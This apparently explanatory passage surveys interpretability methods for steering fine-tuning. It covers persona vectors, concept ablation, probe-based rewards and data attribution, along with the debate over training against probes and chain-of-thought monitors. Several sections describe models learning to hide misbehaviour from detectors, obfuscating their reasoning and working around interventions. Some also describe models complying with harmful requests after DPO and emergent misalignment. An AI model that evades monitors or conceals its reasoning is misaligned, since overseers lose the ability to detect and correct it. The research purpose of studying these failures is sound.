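Bhalla and colleagues argue that all four perform the same operation, which they call explaining away. They start from the exact solution of the fine-tuning objective, in which the trained model is the starting model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward is a sum of separate terms for helpfulness, flattery and so on, $e^{r/\beta}$ is a product with one factor for each concept. Subtracting the flattery term from the reward removes only the flattery factor.

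Steering and prompting can achieve the same by changing the starting model. Let $\pi_0^u$ be the starting model with trait $u$ switched on, either by a vector or by an instruction. The trait's contribution to an answer is then

$$A_u(x,y) = \log \pi_0^{u}(y\mid x) - \log \pi_0(y\mid x)$$

which is large if switching on the trait makes the answer much more likely. For a preference pair, the corrected DPO loss is

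$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta + \lambda\,\Delta A_u\big)$$

$\Delta_\theta$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. $\Delta A_u$ is the trait's contribution to the preferred answer minus its contribution to the rejected one.

Each pair's gradient is weighted in proportion to one minus the sigmoid in this loss. At the start of training $\Delta_\theta$ is zero, so an uncorrected pair has a weight of 0.5. If the trait explains the preference well enough that $\lambda\,\Delta A_u = 2$, the weight falls to about 0.12. Reward shaping uses the score $s$ in place of $A_u$. Filtering out the pair reduces its weight to zero, but the model then also loses anything else it would have learned from that pair.

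The argument helps show what the methods have in common, but it assumes that the concepts are independent and that switching on a trait changes nothing else. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and in practice the four methods gave quite different results.

### Planted traits and formatting habits

The researchers first tested the methods on traits they had planted. They rewrote about 5% of the supervised fine-tuning answers and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs so that the preferred answers showed a trait. The traits included excessive cheerfulness, bureaucratic formality, overconfidence, refusing to take a position, and working the word "goblin" into explanations. They altered the supervised data as well because DPO can hardly reinforce a behavior the model almost never shows.

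This was enough to teach the traits. The model trained on goblin examples mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of reasoning and mathematics tests. Using any of the four methods during DPO generally reduced the planted traits substantially, but token filtering was less reliable for broader traits.

The directions used to detect the traits had F1 scores (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of at least 0.96 for whole answers on held-out examples, so poor detection probably doesn't explain this weakness. Formality is spread across word choice and sentence structure, so removing the most formal words still leaves a formal answer for the model to learn from. The experimental conditions also favoured all four methods, because the researchers knew exactly which trait to look for.

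Token filtering did much better on formatting. DPO on Dolci made the model use more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes, and a text search can count these exactly. The researchers targeted one habit at a time and measured how far each returned to its rate before DPO:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{f_{\text{DPO}} - f_{\text{new}}}{f_{\text{DPO}} - f_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, if DPO raised the share of answers with bold text from 30% to 80%, and a model trained with an intervention used bold text in 40%, the recovery would be 80%. Token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent recovery with little loss of accuracy. The asterisks that mark bold text are easy to remove without changing the rest of the answer.

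However, targeting one habit usually reduced the others too. A linear probe for bold text, for instance, seems to have learned to detect decorated text in general. A developer who wanted fewer emoji might therefore also lose useful tables. Autoencoder features had smaller side effects, probably because feature splitting gives them narrower meanings than a broad concept such as style. But a feature for one kind of bold text misses the other kinds, and the targeted habit fell less.

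### Restoring refusals

Bhalla and colleagues next tried to reverse the loss of safety in four models. They found a refusal direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from the average for harmful prompts, then scored both answers in each pair by how far their activations pointed in that direction. They then filtered out the 5% of pairs with the clearest preference for compliance over refusal.

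Reward shaping added the difference in refusal scores to the DPO loss with a negative $\lambda$, which rewards refusal instead of penalising it. If the scores differ by 2 and $\lambda = -1$, the gradient weight of a pair whose preferred response complies falls from 0.5 to 0.12, and that of a pair whose preferred response refuses rises to 0.88. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen a behaviour that the data only weakly reinforce, whereas filtering can only remove training signal.

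The table gives the average percentage of harmful responses. Each intervention is shown at the best setting the researchers tried.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Steering | Filtering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 21.7 | 5.9 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 | 13.2 | 9.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 | 19.7 | 17.9 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

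DPO made all four models less safe, including Tulu 3 70B, which used a different preference dataset. Reward shaping reduced harmful responses the most and kept most or all of the accuracy that DPO had added. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers left it out.

They conclude that reward shaping is the only method that fairly consistently increases refusals of harmful requests without causing too many refusals of harmless ones. Their own figures are less favourable. The Llama model trained with reward shaping complied with 84.4% of harmless requests, compared with 96.0% after filtering and 98.8% after ordinary DPO. All four models complied with more harmless requests after filtering than after reward shaping, and reward shaping left three of them more reluctant than they had been before DPO. A developer who cares about both kinds of error might reasonably choose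 filtering.

Steering gave the weakest results on three of the models, partly because of how the researchers first applied it. They steered the model away from refusal while it learned the preferred answers, expecting it to compensate by learning to refuse more. This training instead weakened the refusal direction, so subtracting it afterwards was less effective at making the model comply. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model learned to work around the intervention.

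Steering towards refusal on the rejected answers worked better, reducing harmful responses on Tulu 3 70B to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% for the first version. If the model already leans towards refusing when it processes a rejected refusal, the preference pair teaches it less about avoiding refusals.

In the reward-shaping experiments, the researchers computed all refusal scores once from the starting model and stored them, so the model couldn't improve its score by changing its activations. Researchers disagree about what happens when the score is recomputed during training, as it can be in methods like *Features as Rewards* (2026). The model may then learn to raise its score without improving the behavior the score is meant to measure.

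### Habits that are hard to separate

The interventions were much less successful on the four habits identified through the prompt-based view. The best intervention reduced each of them on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Removing the questionable fan fiction from the preference data did not stop DPO from making it more common. The earlier supervised data contained far more of it, and other preference pairs may have reinforced what the model had already learned.

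Flattery was hard to reduce for a similar reason. The model already flattered users heavily before DPO, and the preference data contained few clear examples outside physics. Increasing $\lambda$ brought flattery back to roughly its pre-DPO level but no lower, and very large values reduced accuracy. By contrast, the researchers could easily make the model more playful, though this made it somewhat less accurate. They think an intervention needs a clean, well-represented signal in the data, and that future methods will have to account for how concepts overlap.

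### Persona vectors

Two methods from 2025 had already used internal directions to control what a model learns in fine-tuning. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. As Lambert explains, a developer can obtain a vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. The developer can then use it to monitor a model for the trait, suppress the trait in a finished model, or predict whether a dataset will strengthen it. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector during fine-tuning, as in the first of the four interventions.

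*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preventative steering also changes behaviour that the vector is not meant to affect. The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on data that taught either flattery or hallucination, and added the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. At each strength, they measured the trait, general knowledge and responses to harmful requests.

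Without steering, fine-tuning raised the traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. The strongest steering, which the table compares with no steering, prevented only part of this increase. Attack success is the percentage of harmful requests the model complied with in HarmBench, a standard safety test.

| Model and trait | Trait at strength 3 | Attack success without steering | Attack success at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
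| Llama 3.1 8B, flattery | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, flattery | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, flattery | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on safety than on hallucination. Most of the improvement in safety came at steering strengths of 1.25 or less, where the models still hallucinated in more than 96% of cases. The training data may explain this, because without steering, models trained on hallucinations complied with far more harmful requests than models trained on flattery. The vector may mainly have prevented the hallucination data from weakening the models' refusals.

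The side effects were mostly favourable but hard to predict. When flattery was the target trait, the 14B model's HarmBench score did not change, but its compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Scores on a general knowledge test moved by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series, so a developer who checked only knowledge and the target trait would have missed these effects. Tang and colleagues trained each model only once at each strength, so the small differences for flattery are unreliable.

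### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes a concept during training instead of adding it. The developer identifies one or more directions that represent the unwanted concept and ablates them from the hidden state throughout training. Gradients also pass through the ablation, so the model can't learn to rely on those directions. If the hidden state is $(1, 2)$ and the second number represents the unwanted concept, ablation trains the model with $(1, 0)$, whereas preventative steering with a strength of 5 would train it with $(1, 7)$. The developer removes either intervention after training. Ablation could fail if the model can represent the concept in other directions, or if it needs the concept for the task it is being trained on.

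*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared the two methods with inoculation prompting in nine experiments. Each dataset taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, and the researchers measured how much of each the model learned. One dataset contained dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French. The wanted trait was answering in French, and the unwanted one was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

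On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting balanced the two goals better than concept ablation did, but the confidence intervals were wide and the results varied greatly between experiments. The researchers' own method had the best average results. It trains a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted trait, attaches them during fine-tuning and then discards them.

The comparison also shows that inoculation prompting works poorly when an instruction can't make the model show the unwanted trait. For example, a model may refuse to write hate speech or may not yet be able to use a cipher. In three experiments of this kind, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, ablation did slightly better, and preventative steering worked well in two. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report a consistent result in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*.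 They found that instructions that draw out the trait more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. Developers can therefore test many instructions before they train anything.

Inoculation prompting can also leave a model with the trait, which some prompts can still trigger. Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with an instruction that prevented it from becoming broadly misaligned, but the prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out the misalignment. Riché and colleagues found that even prompts telling the model not to show the trait could trigger it. An auditor who tested only ordinary prompts would probably miss the trait.

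### Tracing a behaviour to preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, start from a change in the model's behaviour and look for the preference pairs that caused it, whereas the methods described so far start from a named trait or a pattern in the data. They studied OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released the training data and the checkpoints from before and after DPO.

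Suppose the model answers prompt $p$ with $r_0$ before DPO and $r_1$ after it. The researchers run both answers through the earlier model and subtract the average activations:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0)$$

They compute a similar vector for each training pair $d$, by subtracting the average activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. The attribution score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors:

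$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_{\text{behaviour}}\cdot v_d}{\lVert v_{\text{behaviour}}\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}$$

A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model in the direction its behaviour changed, and a negative score means it pushes the other way. Influence functions serve a similar purpose but use gradients, which take more computation.

The researchers first compared a random sample of user prompts with a random sample of training pairs and grouped the results, without deciding in advance what to look for. Some groups showed harmless habits, such as putting headings in bold. In another, the model had begun to comply with harmful requests that came with a detailed instruction. Before DPO, it refused such requests. After DPO, it complied about 7.6% of the time if the request ended with an instruction such as "no more than 50 words", but almost never without one. Ordinary safety tests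 would miss this because they rarely add such instructions.

Xiao and Aranguri averaged the vectors from 150 examples of this behaviour and used the result to rank all 378,341 preference pairs. Many of the highest-ranked pairs were mislabelled, with the preferred answer complying and the rejected one refusing. The researchers retrained the model after either removing the top pairs or switching their labels. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining. The gradient method is LESS, which approximates influence, and the judge is a language model that rated how toxic the answers were.

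| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Gradients | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Activations | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen using activations reduced harmful responses by 63%, and switching the pairs' labels reduced them by 78%. Because these results come from retraining, they are much stronger evidence that the pairs caused harmful responses than similarity alone. Gradients and the judge did better when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, so the results do not show that activations always give the best ranking. The results for random removal range from 6.7% to 8.2%, so differences of about one percentage point between methods may be due to chance.

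Part of the 78% also has little to do with finding the right pairs. Switching 30,000 random labels reduced harmful responses by about 35%, perhaps because it weakened DPO's overall effect. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.5% to about 68% whether the researchers chose the pairs at random or from activations. Removing pairs instead of switching their labels caused no clear loss of accuracy, though the model refused slightly more safe requests.

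Ranking the whole dataset cost about \$30 with the activation method, compared with \$320 with gradients and \$500 with the judge. The activation method also helped to identify a broader source of the problem. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and some of them had written a disproportionate share of the preferred answers in the highest-ranked pairs. Removing every pair from the four most over-represented models reduced harmful responses to 2.3%, or to 1.2% with a variant of the ranking that compared each pair with the 150 examples separately.

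These results cover one behaviour in one family of models. Bhalla and colleagues found that Dolci also rewards compliance with unsafe requests, which suggests that the problem is not unique to OLMo 2's data, although the two studies are not fully independent because Aranguri worked on both. Testing the method on other models requires the preference data and the pre-DPO checkpoint, which most developers, including those of other major open models, do not release.

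## The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Some fine-tuning methods, including the version of reward shaping that Bhalla and colleagues tested, use readings of a model's activations to decide what the model learns. Many AI safety researchers object to this because developers will later need the same kind of readings to check whether the model is safe. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the blogger Zvi argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the process behind it or the techniques they use to analyse that process. His title has become the usual name for the practice he opposes.

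The argument has four steps:

1. Auditors need a way to detect misbehaviour that training has not affected.
2. Training against a detector rewards a model for hiding misbehaviour as well as for stopping it.
3. Developers cannot tell which of the two happened without another detector.
4. They should therefore not train against such detectors.

The worry about hiding predates Zvi's post. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, warned that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect (quoted in Byrnes, 2026, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*). Some experiments have found that training against a monitor can produce concealment, including those in OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) and *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026).

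The detector's own score can't show whether training against it reduced false claims or only made them harder to detect. Suppose 20% of a model's claims are false and a probe flags 95% of the false ones, or 19% of all claims (ignoring false alarms). After training against the probe, it flags only 1% of all claims. About 1% of the model's claims may now be false, or 20% may still be false, with the probe catching only one in twenty of them.

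### Objections to the four steps

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (2026) opposes a general taboo on such work. He doesn't know whether frontier developers should use model internals in training, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out.

Leaving a probe out of training doesn't guarantee that it will still work afterwards. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models in a coding environment and found that the internal representations drifted during reinforcement learning whether or not the reward included a probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites their results for four models, where deception probes averaged an AUC of 0.376 on unfamiliar data after training that never used the probes. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so these probes did worse than guessing. But an auditor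 who has to build a new probe still needs the model to contain information the probe can read, and critics fear that training on internals will remove that information.

Nanda also questions how much value there is to protect in current interpretability tools. He knows of no lie detector he trusts, and he considers the use of interpretability in Anthropic's safety reports experimental. This is a fair description of current tools, but a weaker reason to risk the better ones that researchers hope to build.

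Nanda responds to the concern about hiding by arguing that all training optimises a proxy for what developers want. Developers already accept imperfect proxies for outputs, such as reward models, so he sees no fundamental reason to forbid them for internals. Internals might also help developers judge things that are hard to tell from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Wehner and Fritz (2025) make a similar case in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, arguing that a probe can reward a good internal process as well as a good answer.

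A commenter on Nanda's post answered that the order of the proxies matters, because a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning text and then the activations behind it. If the developer trains on the activations and stops seeing bad behaviour, there is nothing further back to check. Others accept Nanda's comparison but draw the opposite conclusion. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), the researcher John Wentworth thinks training on human ratings of outputs is already a mistake, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

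Nanda replies to the commenter that "internals" covers many tools. If training defeats a linear probe, a non-linear probe, probes for other concepts, or an activation oracle (a second model trained to answer questions about activations) may still work. Any of these could be the second detector developers need, provided that it doesn't fail in the same cases as the first. Nobody yet knows how often they would fail together, and Nanda acknowledges that all of the tools may be fragile.

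If some tools fail independently, a complete ban doesn't follow from the first three steps. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes that developers decide which proxies to train on and which to keep for evaluation. The commenter worries that companies won't be so careful. He thinks they will adopt any useful method unless somebody has already shown that it causes concealment, when they should have to show that it doesn't. Nanda replies that outside researchers could easily test for concealment, and that he would probably assign the test to a junior researcher himself. The test would come too late if a company had already released the model, and outsiders couldn't run it if they couldn't reproduce the company's methods.

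### How the signal enters training

Nanda's own concern varies with the method. A developer can add a probe's score to the loss and differentiate through the probe, or can use the score only as part of a reward. Let $s(h_\theta)$ be the score of a probe for some unwanted behaviour, computed from the activations $h_\theta$ of the model in training. Reinforcement learning tries to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(y) - \lambda\, s(h_\theta)\,\big]$$

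where $r$ is the rest of the reward and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The exact gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-\lambda s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, s(h_\theta)\big]$$

The first part uses the score only to make a sampled answer more or less likely in future. The second part passes through the probe and gives the direction in which to change each weight to lower the score, even if the answer stays the same. Standard policy-gradient methods for training language models leave out the second part. Taufeeque and colleagues show theoretically that a probe penalty in these methods acts on what the model writes and gives no direct incentive to change the activations behind it.

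Some commenters still expected models to learn to avoid the probe quickly. One thought that using only the probe's score might be worse than using gradients through it, because the model could learn something that defeats many probes, whereas gradients would mostly teach it to defeat that one. He then noticed that a reward model is much like a probe on a language model's last layer, and that years of training with reward models had not obviously ruined interpretability. Nanda thinks experiments should decide the question.

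Developers can keep the probe fixed or retrain it as the model changes. Nanda worries more about retraining, for example every 100 steps, although he expects it to make the method more effective. If a fixed probe stops working, researchers can probably train a new one afterwards, but repeated retraining puts pressure on the model to become hard to probe at all. A commenter objected that if a model has shifted its representations once in a way that a new linear probe can follow, it may keep doing so. Nanda replied that each round of retraining adds to the pressure, which he expects will eventually make the model hard to probe.

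Nanda's last distinction is whether the model can do well on a task without defeating the developer's intervention. If it can't, the intervention has to be very robust. If it can do well by learning something harmless instead, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than the harmless lesson is to learn. He cites concept ablation fine-tuning as a method where this seems to work to some extent. He would also worry less about training a model to write tidier code than about training it to be honest, because auditors need a working deception detector more than a detector for untidy code.

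Byrnes looks for a more basic separation, between beliefs and desires. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Zvi about the obvious ways of training language models on interpretability, but he thinks human compassion works partly by rewarding people according to what they believe about a friend, even one who is far away. In his account, the reward updates a person's desires but not the beliefs it is based on, so it doesn't directly undermine its own signal. He later added the correction that the reward could still reinforce a plan that escapes detection if the plan arose by chance. Language models also have no known division between beliefs and desires, so his proposal is more a research direction than a defence of current methods.

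### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by its chief scientist Tom McGrath, sets out a programme for using interpretability throughout training. The company's main principle is not to fight gradient descent. In McGrath's example, a model trains on mathematics answers written in pirate speech and learns both the mathematics and the speech. To see what a text would teach, Goodfire compares the gradient at each token with the directions of sparse autoencoder features:

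$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{j,t}\; d_j^\top g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at token $t$, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_{j,t}$ is the feature's activation and $T$ is the number of tokens. Features for pirate speech get large values, but so do features for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So".

McGrath reports that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because training on the data still reinforces pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. He writes that other algorithms can select what a model learns, but he doesn't explain them in detail. He does name concept ablation fine-tuning and preventative steering among the company's inspirations.

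McGrath suggests using tools that need little compute in training, such as sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition, and saving more compute-intensive ones for the final audit, such as activation oracles and AI agents that run their own interpretability experiments. He acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent a second tool can be. He also describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a frontier model.

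Goodfire has a financial interest in this dispute. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (2026) announced a \$150 million investment that valued the company at \$1.25 billion, and described intentional design as the first pillar of its work. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Goodfire charges businesses \$1,000 per user per month for Silico, its platform for designing and debugging models, and that its research contracts can reach seven figures. Some of Nanda's commenters suspected that Goodfire's investors were counting on sales to frontier developers. Nanda doubted it, partly because there are only about five such customers and each could build the methods itself. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), two Goodfire leaders agreed that the techniques were immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet.

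### Using probes to reward corrections

The company's main evidence comes from *Features as Rewards*, in which Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims. Checking facts with a web search is slow and expensive, so the researchers trained probes to predict what such a check would find. They collected Gemma's long answers to questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and checked them by web search, and the researchers used its judgements as training labels for the probes.

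The system uses four probes. One finds each claim in an answer and another estimates whether the claim is false. If the second probe flags a claim, Gemma decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response. The last two probes score retractions and corrections. The reward is a product,

$$R = \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance} \times \text{probe score}$$

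with the original Gemma judging the first two. A response therefore earns little if it is unreadable or off the subject, however much the probe favours it.

The reward probes ran on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The score therefore depends only on the text, so the second part of the gradient above is zero. A probe on a frozen model is close to an ordinary reward model, except that fitting the probe leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Computing rewards for the first 300 of 360 training steps cost about \$3,800, compared with an estimated \$344,000 for Gemini with web search.

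The full system reduced false claims by 58%. For every 100 false claims from the original model, the trained model avoided 10 without help. It avoided another 35 because the system inserted corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which led the model to make fewer mistakes in the rest of the text. The corrections resolved 13 more. The system also generated 32 possible responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them.

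Much of this improvement doesn't depend on training Gemma. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* summary reports that inserting the untrained model's corrections gave a 24.9% reduction through their effect on later text. The 10% reduction is the clearest measure of what the model learned. Making fewer claims doesn't explain it, since without inserted corrections the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard tests hardly changed, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU.

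The probes still worked after training. When the classification probe was applied to the trained model's own activations, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, and it detected 56% of all false claims. These figures don't show whether its accuracy changed, because its earlier validation score (an AUC of 0.94) came from easier conditions. Training had not targeted this probe directly, so the two reward probes are a better test. The researchers used them to choose the best of 32 responses, first with activations from the original model and then with activations from the trained one. The chosen responses succeeded about equally often with either set of activations, although this comparison used a single training run.

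This is good evidence that training did not change the activations in a way that caused errors in the reward probes. It is weaker evidence about the text, because wording that caused a probe to err on one copy would probably cause the same error on the other. Gemini's grades provide some further evidence, since the share of responses it graded as successful rose during training. But Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so its grades and the probes may share some errors. The researchers therefore checked samples by hand.

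Hallucination is also a favourable case because Gemma could always earn a good reward honestly by admitting that a claim might be wrong. This is the kind of easy alternative Nanda has in mind. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe, and accept that more training could reverse this. Goodfire calls the probes' survival only a first data point.

### Training on the reasoning text

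The same dispute applies to chain of thought, which developers can monitor without special tools. In *CoT Monitoring*, adding a reasoning monitor to the reward made agents more capable and better behaved when optimisation was light. But OpenAI suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up the benefits of strong training on the reasoning to keep it monitorable.

The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes reasoning monitors as one layer of defence, most useful against harms that a model can't cause without complex reasoning. The Forum recommends that, all else being equal, developers prefer not to train the reasoning to "look nice".

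Developers have not always managed to follow this norm. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes an error that exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood thinks a check of 100 random reward inputs would probably have caught it. If 8% of the inputs were affected, such a check would miss the error only about 0.02% of the time. An earlier error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, and the same check would have found it at most 1% of the time.

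OpenAI made a similar mistake. Some of its graders could read the reasoning, including one used for 1.5% of the affected training samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a test of how well monitors could use the reasoning gave stable results. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) concludes that this evidence removes about 80% of the added concern. Any damage is hard to measure because the training was so large that an effect too small to detect in the graders' scores could still have changed the model. The reviewer gives about a 3% chance that the model learned to stop mentioning misaligned goals or other worrying things.

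Keeping the reasoning away from the graders may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that training on final outputs alone can make the reasoning less informative, and introduced two ways to reduce the effect. A developer who follows Zvi's rule exactly can therefore still damage the monitor. More encouragingly, OpenAI found in 2026 that models are poor at controlling their reasoning text on request, and get worse at it with more post-training. A model that can't shape its reasoning deliberately may also struggle to hide things in it. However, OpenAI tested only how models responded to instructions, and training may change the reasoning text even if the model can't change it deliberately.

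### Evidence that would favour each side

A fall in the detector's score is compatible with both views, so a useful experiment needs models whose misbehaviour researchers can measure independently of the detector. They could plant a known behaviour, then train one copy of the model with a probe in the reward and another on the same task without the probe. The second copy is necessary because ordinary reinforcement learning can also make probes fail.

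The critics' worry would be justified if the first copy kept misbehaving and detectors held out of its training failed more often on it than on the second copy. Nanda's position would be weakened further if very different tools failed together, or if new probes trained on labelled examples could no longer find the behaviour. His position would gain support if the misbehaviour became rarer and the held-out detectors still caught most of what remained. Taufeeque and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. In their coding environment, training could produce honest models when the probe penalty and the penalty for moving away from the starting model were both large enough. The result would be more convincing if it held under much longer training and on tasks where the honest solution is hard to find.

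The new probes also need careful checking. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained on both compliant and deceptive examples separated true from false perfectly at the last layer, where probes trained only on compliant examples scored near zero. In another test, a newly fitted probe and an older fixed one were both perfect on held-out compliant examples, but on the same deceptive examples the new probe scored 0.080 and the older one 0.986. A researcher who refitted a probe without examples of deception might therefore conclude that training had destroyed a signal that was still there.

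## Improving a finished model with explanations

Developers and users can also improve a model after its main training. External methods change the prompt so that the model writes out its reasoning or bases its answers on documents. Internal methods change the model's activations as it runs or rewrite a small part of its weights.

### Prompts that ask for or supply reasoning

A user can add "explain each step before you answer" to the question about Dallas, and the model may write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. This can make answers more accurate because every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. The model can then spread a calculation over many passes through its layers instead of fitting it into one, and the text stores the intermediate results.

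A user can also supply the reasoning in the prompt. Suppose a shop wants a model to decide refund requests. It could include three solved cases, each of which gives the purchase date, compares it with a 30-day limit and states the decision. The model will tend to follow the same pattern for a new customer, and an employee can check the date and the limit in seconds.

Both kinds of prompt make an output more explainable in that it contains claims a reader can check. If a model gets each of five steps right 95% of the time, independently, it gets the whole chain right only 77% of the time. When the chain fails, written steps help the reader find the mistake. But the steps may leave out what decided the answer, as the tests with planted hints showed. For example, the shop's model might refuse rude customers more often but cite the 30-day limit every time. The solved cases could make the omission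 harder to notice, because they show the model what an acceptable reason looks like.

Current reasoning models write out their steps without being asked, so a general request for reasoning probably adds less than it once did. Solved cases and rules can still help, since the model has no other source for the shop's time limit.

### Retrieved documents and citations

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called a retriever searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. Many retrievers turn the question and each passage into vectors, $q$ and $d$, and rank the passages by

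$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The model then answers from the top few passages and cites them. The documents can be private or newer than the training data, and the reader can check each claim against its source.

A citation can mislead even if the passage supports the claim. The passage may be wrong, or the retriever may have missed others that contradict it. The model may also have learned the answer in training and cited a passage that happened to agree. To test for this with a question about the capital of Texas, an investigator can change "Austin" to "Houston" in the retrieved passage and ask again. If the answer is still "Austin", the model probably didn't rely on the passage. This is reassuring for a stable fact like a state capital, but it is a serious fault when the passage contains information that changes often, such as this week's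 prices.

Internal methods can sometimes correct this fault. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang and colleagues) describes work that traced conflicts between a model's memory and its documents to particular attention heads. Suppressing those heads changed how much the model relied on its memory and how much on the documents. Other researchers found heads that make a model repeat irrelevant words from its context, and ablated them to reduce the repetition.

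### Building a steering vector

A developer builds a steering vector from examples that show a concept and examples that don't. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, used 72 of each for every one of 500 concepts. One of the methods they tested subtracts the average activations:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-} h$$

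$H^+$ and $H^-$ are the activations from the two groups. If their averages are $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the difference is $(2, 0)$, which becomes $(1, 0)$ when scaled to length 1.

The vector captures every consistent difference between the groups, including unintended ones. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and the model under study wrote those without it, so a vector may also contain some of GPT-4o-mini's style. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, had one model write both answers to each instruction, which should reduce this problem. The developer also has to decide where to record the activations. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) considers the point just before the answer, the answer's last token, and an average over all the answer's tokens.

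The next choice is the strength, $\alpha$. AxBench sets it to a chosen factor times the concept's largest activation. For example, a factor of 0.5 and a largest activation of 8 give $\alpha = 4$. For each concept, AxBench tried 14 factors on ten instructions, picked the factor that did best on five of them, and reported its score on the other five.

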